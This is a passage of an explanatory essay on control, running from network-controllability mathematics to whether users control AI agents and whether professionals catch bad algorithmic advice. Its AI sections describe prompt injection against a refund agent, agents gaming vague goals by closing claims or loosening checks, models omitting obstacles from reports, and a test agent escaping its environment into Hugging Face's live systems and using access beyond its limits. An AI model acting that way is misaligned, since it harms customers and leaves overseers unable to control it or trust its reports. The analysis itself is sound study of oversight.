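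Suppose that a woman controls a heat pump that serves two rooms and can either warm or cool them. Let x₁ be the pump's output, and let x₂ and x₃ be how far each room is above the outdoor temperature. Her only input turns the output up or down. If the rooms are perfectly insulated, the equations are:

x₁′ = u, x₂′ = x₁, x₃′ = x₁

The three columns of C are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The last adds nothing, so the rank is two and the system fails the test. Both rooms always receive the same amount of heat, so the difference between them, x₂ − x₃, never changes. If one room starts three degrees warmer than the other, it stays three degrees warmer whatever she does.

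Now suppose that the rooms lose heat at rates p and q:

x₂′ = x₁ − px₂, x₃′ = x₁ − qx₃

The third column becomes (0, −p, −q). If p and q differ, this column is linearly independent of the first two, so the rank is three and her single input is enough to steer the whole system.

She can exploit the different rates by timing her inputs. Suppose that in an hour the first room keeps half of any extra warmth and the second keeps a quarter. Both rooms start at the outdoor temperature, and she wants to warm only the first, by 10 degrees. She first heats both rooms by 40 degrees with a short blast. An hour later, they are 20 and 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. A short blast of cooling then takes 10 degrees off each, which leaves the first room 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature and the second back at it.

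This success lasts only a moment, because the first room immediately begins to cool and she cannot keep it warm without heating the second. Kalman's test covers reaching a state, not staying in it. The method can also take a lot of heat. If the second room kept 45 per cent of its extra warmth instead of 25, the first blast would have to raise both rooms by 200 degrees. Both buildings pass the test because it depends only on whether the two rates differ, not on how much.

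### The dispute over driver nodes

Liu and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts, called driver nodes, that would give full control of a real network if each received its own signal. Researchers rarely know how strongly the parts of a real network affect one another, so the method uses only the pattern of links. The results hold for almost all possible link strengths.

The method is to find the largest set of links in which no two links start at the same part or end at the same part. A part is matched if one of these links points to it. Every unmatched part needs an input of its own:

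number of driver nodes = number of parts − number of matched parts (or 1, if every part is matched)

In the perfectly insulated building, the pump has a link to each of the two rooms. Only one of these links can be in the set because both start at the pump. This leaves the pump and one room unmatched, so the building needs two inputs, such as the pump and a separate heater in that room. A chain in which each part drives the next needs only one input, at its start.

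Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks. Networks of genes that regulate one another needed separate inputs to about 80 per cent of their parts, and the Texas power grid needed them to about a third. Some networks of people needed very few inputs. One driver node was enough for 77 people in a manufacturing company, and two were enough for 46 people in a consulting firm. The driver nodes tended not to be the best-connected parts. The calculation assumes that people respond to one another according to fixed linear rules, so it does not show that one person could control the manufacturing company.

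In *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected to a different assumption, that most parts of the networks in Liu and colleagues' data stay as they are unless something acts on them. Proteins break down at their own rates, and neurons return to a resting level when nothing stimulates them. If every part has its own rate of decay, the method can treat each part as having a link to itself. Every part is then matched, and the network needs only one input, whatever its pattern of links.

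A single input can act on a network at many points. In Cowan and colleagues' simplest proof, one signal goes directly to every part of the network. They also prove that the signal only needs to go directly to a set of parts from which links lead to all the others. In the building, it only needs to go to the pump.

Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one signal could control a power grid or a food web "neither reasonable nor practical". They used it to argue that counting driver nodes is the wrong approach, and thought it more important to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable.

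Liu and Barabási replied in a review, *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015), that the result depends on the parts having different rates. If every part decays at the same rate, the rank is the same as if none decayed. In the building, the difference between the rooms would then shrink at a speed the woman could not change. However, Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi show in *Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* (2025) that designers can make certain networks controllable by giving some parts a more complex internal state, without adding links or requiring the parts to have different internal dynamics.

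The mathematics is sound on both sides. Cowan and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for most natural systems, whose parts rarely have identical rates. But the heating example supports their warning about almost uncontrollable systems, because when the rates are similar, one input may be enough only in theory.

### What it costs to use few inputs

Researchers measure the effort of control by squaring the size of the input at each moment and adding up the results. They call the total the control energy, although in a social network it isn't physical energy.

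*Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives the example of a chain in which each part passes on half of what it receives. The controller can act only on the first part. To set the last part to 1, it needs an input of 2 in a chain of two parts, 4 in a chain of three and 512 in a chain of ten. The energy is the square of the input, so a chain of ten requires 262,144 units. The chain satisfies Kalman's test at any length, but no real device could supply the input for a long one.

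In a broad class of stable networks, the energy needed to reach the most difficult states provably grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of controlled parts stays the same. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* gives the growth as roughly e^(N/N_D), where N is the number of parts and N_D is the number of controlled parts, called drivers. For 100 parts, this factor is about 10⁴³ with one driver, 22,000 with ten and 7 with fifty. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) reports that using the smallest possible set of drivers often takes so much energy that the controller cannot reach the target in practice.

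How much input a controller needs depends on the links between the parts as well as on the number of parts. If each part of the chain passed on everything it received, an input of 1 would be enough at any length. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a ring of parts with suitably unequal links that a controller can steer from one point, with energy that stays within a fixed limit however large the ring is. Lisbon's drilled sailors may have had a similar advantage, since they passed on the centre's orders with little loss.

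The energy needed to control a system also depends on where the inputs go. Ballotta and colleagues discuss models of the human brain with 90 regions, in which a single region could in principle control all the others, but the energy required varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. Well-placed inputs to about 10 per cent of the regions required about as much energy as inputs to all 90.

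*Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) finds that the energy needed to control a network falls exponentially as the controller targets fewer of its parts. A manager who wants to control only a company's total output may therefore be able to do so, even if she could never set the output of each employee.

The controller must also work out which inputs to use. *Global network control from local information* (2025) notes that the standard way to calculate them can fail in large networks, even provably controllable ones. Trial and error may not be possible either. *Task-Dependent Weighted Average Energy Controllability Score for Network Intervention* (2026) notes that ethical and practical constraints often prevent researchers from intervening repeatedly in brains and social networks.

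These results support a weaker version of Kono's contrast. One person is more likely to be able to control a notebook than a network of thousands of parts, because controlling a system usually takes more effort when it has more parts. But this is a difference of degree, and a well-designed large network may be easier to control than a badly designed small one.

### When part of the system pushes back

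The rooms did not try to stay cold. To add an opponent, suppose that a captain is towing a barge to a quay 10 kilometres away while another boat pulls on it. Let x be the barge's distance from the quay:

x′ = u + d

The captain chooses u, which can be at most U in either direction, and the opponent chooses d, which can be at most D. If D is at least as large as U, the opponent can simply pull away from the quay at full strength, and the barge will never get any closer. If U is larger, the captain can pull towards the quay at full strength, and the barge will approach at a speed of at least U − D. The captain can therefore force the outcome only if U exceeds D. The longest it can take is:

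time = distance ÷ (U − D)

If U is 3 kilometres an hour and D is 1, the barge arrives within 10 ÷ 2 = 5 hours. Without an opponent, it would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The maximum time rises quickly as D approaches U, to 10 hours if D is 2 and 100 hours if D is 2.9.

Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems*, study a more general version of this problem, in which some of a system's actuators (the devices through which a controller acts) stop obeying but keep their full power. They compare the fastest time in which the undamaged system could reach its target with the time the damaged system needs in the worst case. Suppose the opposing boat was originally one of the captain's own. Together, the two boats would have moved the barge at 4 kilometres an hour and arrived in two and a half hours. The trip now takes twice as long because the captain has lost that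 boat's help and must also overcome its resistance.

Bouvier and Ornik use a theorem by the mathematician Otomar Hájek to turn the contest into a problem without an opponent. In this problem, the controller has only the power left after cancelling the worst the opponent can do. The captain has 2 kilometres an hour left in either direction. In a system with many parts, the controller must be able to cancel the opponent's effect in every direction that matters, so total strength is not enough. For example, a powerful engine will not help a captain who has no way to counter a sideways pull. The analysis assumes that the controller can measure the opposing actuators' actions in real time.

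Bouvier, Nandanoori and Ornik (2023) show in *Losing Control of your Network?* that losing control of some actuators at a single node can destabilise a whole network.

To have control in the worst case, a captain needs U to exceed D. This applies whether the other captain is hostile or the other boat is broken, since d can be anything within its limits. A captain with the weaker boat may still reach the quay if the other captain is careless, but she cannot count on it. A captain with the stronger boat has independent control of where the barge goes, in the earlier sense, because she does not need the other captain to cooperate.

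### Having enough responses

Strength is not the only thing a controller can lack. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is about the number of different responses available. It assumes that the controller knows which disturbance has occurred and then chooses a response, and that the two together determine the outcome. It also assumes that if the response stays the same, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then:

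number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Each response can turn at most one disturbance into any given outcome, so three responses can turn at most three disturbances into the same outcome. With 12 disturbances, there must therefore be at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 outcomes.

Suppose a clock may be showing any of the 12 hours. A man can leave it alone, move it forward four hours or move it forward eight. He can always make it show one of four hours (12, 1, 2 or 3), but he cannot narrow the result further. To make it show 12 every time, he would need 12 different responses, one for each starting hour.

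The law gives the minimum number of outcomes, which a badly chosen set of responses may not achieve. If the man could only leave the clock alone or move it forward by one or two whole days, his three responses would all have the same effect, and there would still be 12 outcomes.

The assumption that different disturbances lead to different outcomes is often false, and control can then be much easier. A thick wall keeps out wind from every direction, so the people inside do not need a separate response to each wind. Controllers can also rely on devices that respond for them. A driver using cruise control does not have to respond to each hill. The law still applies to the driver and the device together, but the driver supplies only a few of the responses.

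### How many robots one person can direct

Even a controller with enough strength and enough responses may not have the time to use them. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can manage. They called this number the fan-out. In its common form, the formula is:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

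Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give it new instructions. Suppose a robot can search a building for 120 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 20 seconds. The fan-out, or the number of such robots one operator can handle, is 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7, because the operator has time to help six others while the first robot works.

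The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the operator moves instantly from one robot to the next and no two robots need help at the same time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008) added the time aircraft spend waiting for their operator. This reduced the predicted number of aircraft by up to 67 per cent in their simulation, mainly because operators lost track of what was happening. If each robot in the example waited 10 seconds while the operator worked out what it was doing, the fan-out would fall to 120 ÷ (20 + 10) + 1 = 5.

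Yet one person has directed far more than seven robots. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker (2023) answered yes to the question in their paper's title, *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied the final field exercise of a programme run by DARPA, the United States military's research agency, at an army training site built to resemble a town. A trained commander directed a swarm of ground and air robots by selecting tactics, which software turned into tasks for individual robots. The commander's estimated workload frequently rose above the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

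This is good evidence that such control is possible, but weaker evidence that it is dependable. The results come from a single team with a trained commander, and frequent overload left little attention for anything unexpected.

The result is compatible with the fan-out formula if the operator directs groups rather than individual robots. Seven groups of 15 make 105 robots, but the operator has only seven things to attend to. As in the insulated building, one instruction to a group cannot account for differences among its members, so the operator may control where a group goes without controlling which robot enters which doorway. Software has to make those choices, and the operator's control of the mission depends on how well it makes them.

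### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations assume that the controller knows how the parts affect one another. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* notes that this is rarely true of complex systems. In 2015, for example, maps of how human proteins interact covered less than 20 per cent of the possible interactions.

Linear equations can also be misleading, because most real systems are not linear. According to the review, a linear approximation can fail the test of controllability even when the system itself is controllable. The review uses a model of a car as an example. A car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can get it into a space beside it by going forwards and backwards while turning the wheel. An approximation that covers only small movements wrongly suggests that this is impossible.

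A more serious omission is learning. The table A stays the same however often the controller acts, so an input always has the same effect in a given state. Suppose the people in the two rooms learn that a blast of heat comes before a blast of cooling, and start opening the windows as soon as the pump gets louder. The woman's timing no longer works, and any new timing she finds will work only until they learn that too. The opponent in the barge example can choose any pull within a fixed limit, but cannot learn to exceed that limit. The assumption of a fixed table does not fit a casino's tracking system, which learns when each gambler is likely to leave, or teams of AI agents that adapt to their instructions.

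The people in a system can also change what they want. The fishermen of St Brieuc Bay accepted a plan and later raided the reserve, which no fixed table of effects could represent. Controllers can change their minds too. Chin and colleagues require controllers to be able to keep setting new goals, but most of these calculations assume a fixed target. If the captain's employer keeps choosing a more distant quay, the barge will catch up only if the destination moves away more slowly than 2 kilometres an hour, the speed the captain can guarantee.

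The models also treat the goal as coming from outside the system, so they cannot represent a case like Latour's gun, which changes what its owner wants.

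## Whether a user controls an AI system

Clark and Chalmers's main example of something that extends a person's mind was a notebook, but Clark now thinks that AI systems can extend people's minds too. If he is right, and if one person can control an extended mind, as Kono argues, then people should be able to control the AI systems they rely on most.

### AI as an extension of its user

Clark made the argument in a 2025 article on generative AI, which produces text, images and other material on request. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he held that such systems can in principle be part of an extended mind, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning they should be as careful about the thinking they hand over to AI as about what they let into their own heads. In an interview that Downes (2025) quotes, Clark expected people to extend their minds routinely with "more personalized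 A.I."

Telakivi and colleagues call such systems AI extenders, a term they take from Hernández-Orallo and Vold. An AI extender performs a substantial part of its user's own thinking and so gives the user a new ability. In one of their examples, a taxi driver who always follows a navigation app finds her way around the city very competently but would hardly manage without it.

On their account, a moral agent must be able to choose freely, work out what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on the result. They use imaginary cases to show that an extender could supply or remove each of these abilities. Riku cannot recognise other people's emotions, so he often upsets someone without noticing and never asks himself what to do about it. A helmet that reads faces and tones of voice lets him notice and consider how to respond. Reko installs an assistant that plans his day, drafts his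 messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task, until his choices come from the device and he no longer feels in charge of them. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes shows him events that never happened, and his moral reasoning goes wrong because he believes them.

Telakivi and colleagues notice that we readily say Riku and his helmet together form a moral agent, but regard Reko as a moral agent whose device gets in his way. They suggest that a device is part of the agent if it supplies one of the abilities that make someone an agent. For Kono, this rule has the same drawback as excluding hostile tools, because users would then control their extenders by definition.

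The account also leaves out many current systems. Hernández-Orallo and Vold define an extender as a non-autonomous part of a system that is autonomous as a whole, and contrast it with a delivery robot. They treat a person A who uses an extender E as one extended agent, written A[E], rather than a team of two, A+E. A navigation app that leaves the steering to the driver fits this definition. An AI agent is an autonomous part, closer to the robot, because it largely selects the steps it takes to carry out a task.

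Even a chatbot that only answers questions may fail Clark's conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, notes that earlier tools stored information or did calculations, whereas generative AI composes the thought itself. A sensible user therefore adjusts her trust to the system's reliability instead of accepting its answers automatically. The review calls this adaptive extension, as distinct from the constitutive extension of a notebook. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) also proposes a separate term for writing and drawing with generative AI, which it places between a person's intention and an extension of the mind.

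This is awkward for the sole-control claim because, as with Otto's notebook, the checking that keeps a user in control also makes the AI look like something she consults rather than part of her mind. Clark could reply that people don't trust all their memories equally either, since they accept a friend's name without thinking but double-check a date. An AI system could then be part of a user's mind for the tasks it does reliably. But she would have to know which tasks those are, and they can change whenever the developer updates the system.

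### Who sets what

*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions in the manner of Clark. When a user types a question, a program searches a database of 58 of Clark's publications for relevant passages. It combines an instruction, the passages and the question into a single text and sends this to one of OpenAI's models, along with a further instruction to impersonate Clark. At one setting, the program adds five passages averaging about 860 words each, so a nine-word question can reach the model with about 4,300 words that the user neither wrote nor chose.

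Smart and colleagues conclude that the model and its database are not themselves an extended cognitive system. But their design shows that a user may supply only a small part of what a model receives.

In an invented example, an online shoe shop has 400 unanswered refund claims. It runs an AI agent, built on another company's model, that can read customers' emails, look up orders, make payments and send replies. The shop's managers have instructed the agent to refund shoes returned within 30 days and to ask a member of staff before paying more than £100. A supervisor tells the agent to clear the backlog by Friday.

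| Party | What it sets | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, updates and availability | How the agent tends to behave in every shop that uses it |
| Shop | Standing instructions and access to the payment system | The agent's powers, such as the most it can pay |
| Supervisor | The task and the deadline | Whether the agent works on the backlog, and when it stops |
| Customer | The text of one claim | Normally nothing, though a planted instruction may change this |

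The developer has the widest control, including the power to withdraw the model, but knows nothing about the 400 claims. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) recounts how the United States government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it briefly suspended both models for everyone. New Scientist reports that Clark himself worries about how vulnerable people become if they depend on online AI services that may fail. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that cutting someone off from a system she reasons with interferes with her thinking and needs a proportionate justification, even if the system only supports her mind and is not part of it.

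The shop's managers control the agent's powers, but may lose track of their own rules. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) explains that when business rules move from formal software into an agent's instructions, they may have no owner, version history or record of tests. It calls the resulting burden "rule debt". For example, if someone told the agent before Christmas to be generous to regular customers and then left the company, the agent may still be following that policy in June, even though none of the managers remembers it.

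Customers can describe their shoes, but the agent decides whether to give a refund, so customers normally have influence rather than control. The exception is prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an AI system will read. For example, a customer might write in her email that management has already approved her full refund. A clerk would recognise this as the customer's own claim, but the agent might act on it as if it came from the managers. She would control whether she got a refund if this worked nine times out of ten, but would only have influenced the decision if it worked once by luck.

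Outsiders could also take over the agent entirely. Suppose a thief steals a manager's password and rewrites the agent's instructions so that it pays refunds into his own account. The shop would still own the agent, but would no longer control what it paid or to whom.

### What the supervisor controls

The supervisor sets the goal, but her instruction leaves much of it unspecified. Clearing the backlog could mean paying every valid claim, answering every customer or leaving no claim open. An agent could achieve the last of these by closing every claim that arrived without a photograph. In a similar example from DeBardeleben, an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation could get it to finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, which would hide the problem the scientists needed to know about.

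The agent also chooses most of the steps. It decides which claims to handle first, whether a scuffed sole counts as wear and what to do if the warehouse has no record of a return. The supervisor could settle such questions in advance, but only the ones she thinks of. She could also decide all 400 cases herself, but then she would not need the agent.

She mainly sees a report, perhaps that the agent paid 290 claims and refused 110. She can also check a sample. If the agent got 20 of the 400 claims wrong and she checks 20 at random, she has about a 35 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. She would do better if the report identified claims worth checking, such as 60 for which the warehouse records were unavailable.

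Current models do not always mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but more often failed to mention such obstacles in two tests. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also says that the models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

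Chin and colleagues list distorted information among the causes of a failed control loop. A supervisor who doesn't know that the warehouse records were missing has no reason to intervene, even though she has the power to. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding tool, by adding instructions to it. How much a user can observe therefore depends partly on instructions someone else wrote.

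The agent's working notes could help the supervisor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how that model can keep notes in Codex during jobs too long for it to process at once. These notes resemble Otto's notebook, except that the AI system writes and relies on them. The supervisor could read such notes if the shop let her, but they might omit the same obstacles that the report leaves out.

She can stop the agent at any time, but that doesn't reverse what it has already done. Suppose she stops it after 250 claims, when it has paid 180, at an average of £60, and refused 70. This protects the other 150 customers from its mistakes, but £10,800 has already left the shop's account. She can write to the 70 customers it refused and reverse those decisions, but recovering money from people who should not have received it requires their cooperation. The shop could give her time to correct mistakes by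 holding every payment until the evening, but customers would have to wait for their money.

Her control is not exclusive, because the managers and the developer can also change what the agent does. It is also not independent, because they could withdraw the agent or its access to the payment system. Whether her control is sufficient depends on the goal. Her instruction is probably enough to ensure that every customer gets an answer by Friday, but not to ensure that every answer is right.

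The supervisor's lack of control does not mean that the agent has it. Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. If the agent confuses two customers' orders and pays the wrong one, the result is one that neither the supervisor nor the agent was aiming for.

### How much work a user can hand over

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

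The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours might be about 4 or 23.

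A time horizon resembles Shepherd's measure of control, which is a rate of success. Someone who gives a model a task at the limit of its horizon has a degree of control of 0.5 over whether the task gets done. She can improve on this if she can recognise failure and try again. Three independent attempts would give her an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³). She can do this with a program that she can run and test, but a second attempt at the refunds would not recover the money paid out in the first.

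Success rates in ordinary work are lower than METR's horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from November 2026, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the training of models to 25 per cent for writing the software that serves them to users. The supervisor would therefore need success rates for refund claims, and could not infer them from an agent's results in programming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

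### An agent that went beyond its limits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an agent on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. As DeBardeleben recounts, the agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw. While looking for solutions to the benchmark, it broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, and no person had directed each step.

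DeBardeleben disagrees that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploitation and had weakened its tendency to refuse such requests. The agent kept pursuing this goal after the barriers around it failed. OpenAI lost control because it could not keep the agent within the limits it wanted, even though the agent was still pursuing the goal OpenAI had chosen.

The refund agent could do something similar on a smaller scale. If it could not open the warehouse records, it might log in with an employee's password it found in an old email. This would help clear the backlog, but nobody at the shop had authorised it.

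OpenAI based a new test on the Hugging Face incident to find out whether models stay within their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its limits in 48 per cent of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in live service, while GPT-6 Astra never did. One test cannot cover every situation in which an agent might exceed its limits, but the size of the difference shows how much depends on the developer. A user who gave both models the same task would get very different behaviour.

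### When one person no longer needs staff

Better-behaved agents could create the opposite problem by letting one person control what once needed many people. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. These researchers evidently thought that agents could replace much of their colleagues' work, though people don't always act on such answers. By the fan-out formula, a supervisor could run 13 agents if each worked for two hours between ten-minute checks.

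In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old limit on power. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems that obeyed every instruction could do things that those people would have prevented.

The argument fits the distinction between sufficient and independent control. A ruler whose officials usually obey has sufficient control, but would lose it if they stopped cooperating. Even Lisbon's drilled sailors could desert. With obedient machines, the ruler would no longer need anyone's cooperation to carry out an order, which would bring the ruler closer to independent control.

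Suppose the owner of the shoe shop is short of cash and orders that every claim over £50 be refused, including valid ones. If 12 clerks handle the claims, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the order, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. If the claims are instead handled by an agent that always obeys, run by one supervisor who has the same 10 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the order, the chance is only 10 per cent. The 72 per cent figure assumes that the clerks decide independently. In practice they may all fear for their jobs, or one clerk's refusal may encourage the rest.

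An obvious objection is that fear often leads staff to carry out orders they know to be wrong. DeBardeleben emphasises that people who exercise authority know that misusing it can damage their own futures, whereas an AI system has no career or professional standing to lose. A clerk therefore has a reason, which a machine lacks, to refuse an unlawful order. But an employer can exploit the same concern by threatening to dismiss anyone who disobeys, and that threat would not work on a machine. The argument therefore requires only that some people refuse some of the time.

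Another objection is that AI systems can refuse too, because developers train them to. The Hugging Face incident supports this, as OpenAI had to weaken the model's refusals for its test. But it also shows that a developer can remove those refusals. And if 12 agents run on the same model, they are likely to give the same answer to the same order. If that model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agent refuses stays close to 10 per cent, however many the owner runs. Human staff differ in conscience and circumstances, so it is harder for a leader to get everyone to obey at once.

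The owner would also still depend on the developer, as Anthropic's suspension of its models shows. Replacing staff with agents moves the power to refuse from many employees to a few suppliers. Their power to refuse could restrain a shopkeeper, or a government that rents its AI from a company it cannot command, but it offers little protection against the developer itself or a government that can give the developer orders.

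AI agents do not always obey their users, and some have exceeded their limits and left obstacles out of their reports. But such failures do not restrain a leader as the consciences of human staff can. An agent that breaks into a warehouse database is no more likely than any other agent to object to cheating customers. Making agents follow instructions more faithfully would reduce the risk of accidents, but it would also make them more useful to a leader whom staff would have resisted.

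One response would be to give AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben warns that a system with an interest in its own survival might resist being switched off or hide its defects, and proposes instead that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. In the shoe shop, a second system or a person could review every refusal over £50. This would restrain the owner only if somebody else controlled the reviewer. An owner who could rewrite both systems' instructions, or dismiss the person, could still have the order carried out.

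## Whether people stay in control when an algorithm advises them

The shoe shop's agent pays refunds by itself, but much of the software institutions use only gives advice. A benefits caseworker who sees a risk score of 82 still decides whether to ask the claimant for more documents. How much control she has over that decision depends on whether she overrides bad advice, whether the advice changes how she weighs the rest of the file, and whether it changes what she is trying to achieve. Experiments can measure each of these separately.

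A common fear is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without questioning it. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice that one would do better to follow. Either can reduce a person's control over the result.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose that a program recommends paying or refusing each of 1,000 claims, and is right 90 per cent of the time. A caseworker wants to pay the valid claims and refuse the rest. Let c be the share of the program's errors that she catches, and f the share of its good recommendations that she wrongly rejects. There are only two possible decisions, so rejecting a wrong recommendation always produces the right one:

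right decisions = 900 × (1 − f) + 100 × c

overrides = 900 × f + 100 × c

The table applies these formulas to four caseworkers.

| Caseworker | Errors caught | Good advice rejected | Overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides rarely and accurately | 30% | 0% | 30 | 930 |
| Overrides more often, with some mistakes | 55% | 5% | 100 | 910 |
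| Overrides at random | 10% | 10% | 100 | 820 |

The caseworker who overrides only 3 per cent of recommendations gets the most decisions right, although she misses 70 of the program's 100 errors. Of the two who override 10 per cent, one gets 90 more decisions right than the other. Overriding helps only if a caseworker is more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one (c > 9f). If the program were right only half the time, she would just have to be more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a right one (c > f).

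People should usually follow good advice, so a low override rate does not by itself show whether they have kept or lost control. If an update reduced the program's accuracy to 60 per cent, the caseworker who follows everything would get 600 of 1,000 decisions right. One who still caught 30 per cent of the errors, and rejected no good advice, would get 720 right. By Shepherd's measure, a fair test of a caseworker's control has to include circumstances in which the program is wrong, so an experiment needs to include bad advice and establish what people would have decided without it.

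The Public Safety Assessment is a risk assessment that American judges consult when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions. But in a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, which *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises, giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Judges may often agree with the tool because they would have made the same decision anyway.

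People's actions can also be a poor guide to their authority. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) discuss software that guides students through a course. They define agency by who can initiate, veto or override a decision, and warn against inferring it from how active a student seems. A student may make dozens of choices while the software tightly limits the options.

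### Whether professionals catch bad advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that uses a language model to search and cite medical texts. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

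In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (65 per cent). In another 171 cases, the physician was wrong and CORA was right, and the physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 (64 per cent). Someone with a strong automation bias would have adopted nearly all of CORA's answers, right or wrong, so these physicians were using some judgement. But they still gave up their right answer in about a third of the first 48 cases.

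These figures also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent. A physician who accepted all of its answers would therefore have done better than the physicians did, on average, with CORA's help. That would be a reason to rely on CORA for questions like these, but that physician would have no protection against its mistakes.

Whether the physicians resisted CORA's wrong answers depended heavily on its citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Citations also helped them to accept good advice. They adopted CORA's right answers 77 per cent of the time when they saw support in a citation, and 34 per cent when they did not.

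Chanda and colleagues did not decide at random which answers would seem well supported, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, and a second look alone might have helped a little. Even so, the result is a warning for designers who expect citations to keep users in control. Nava, for example, has developed a chatbot that gives caseworkers direct citations to vetted sources. Caseworkers can use these citations to check an answer, but they may also be persuaded by a citation to accept a wrong one.

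Explanations are not a reliable remedy either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors with AI were not reliably better than the AI alone.

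Bad advice does less damage when it is rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. There were 12 recorded cases of harm from adopting these errors, which is 0.2 per cent of all observations but 10 per cent of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital can use the first percentage to estimate how often patients are at risk, but the second is a better measure of the pathologists' control. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have made some of the same mistakes without AI.

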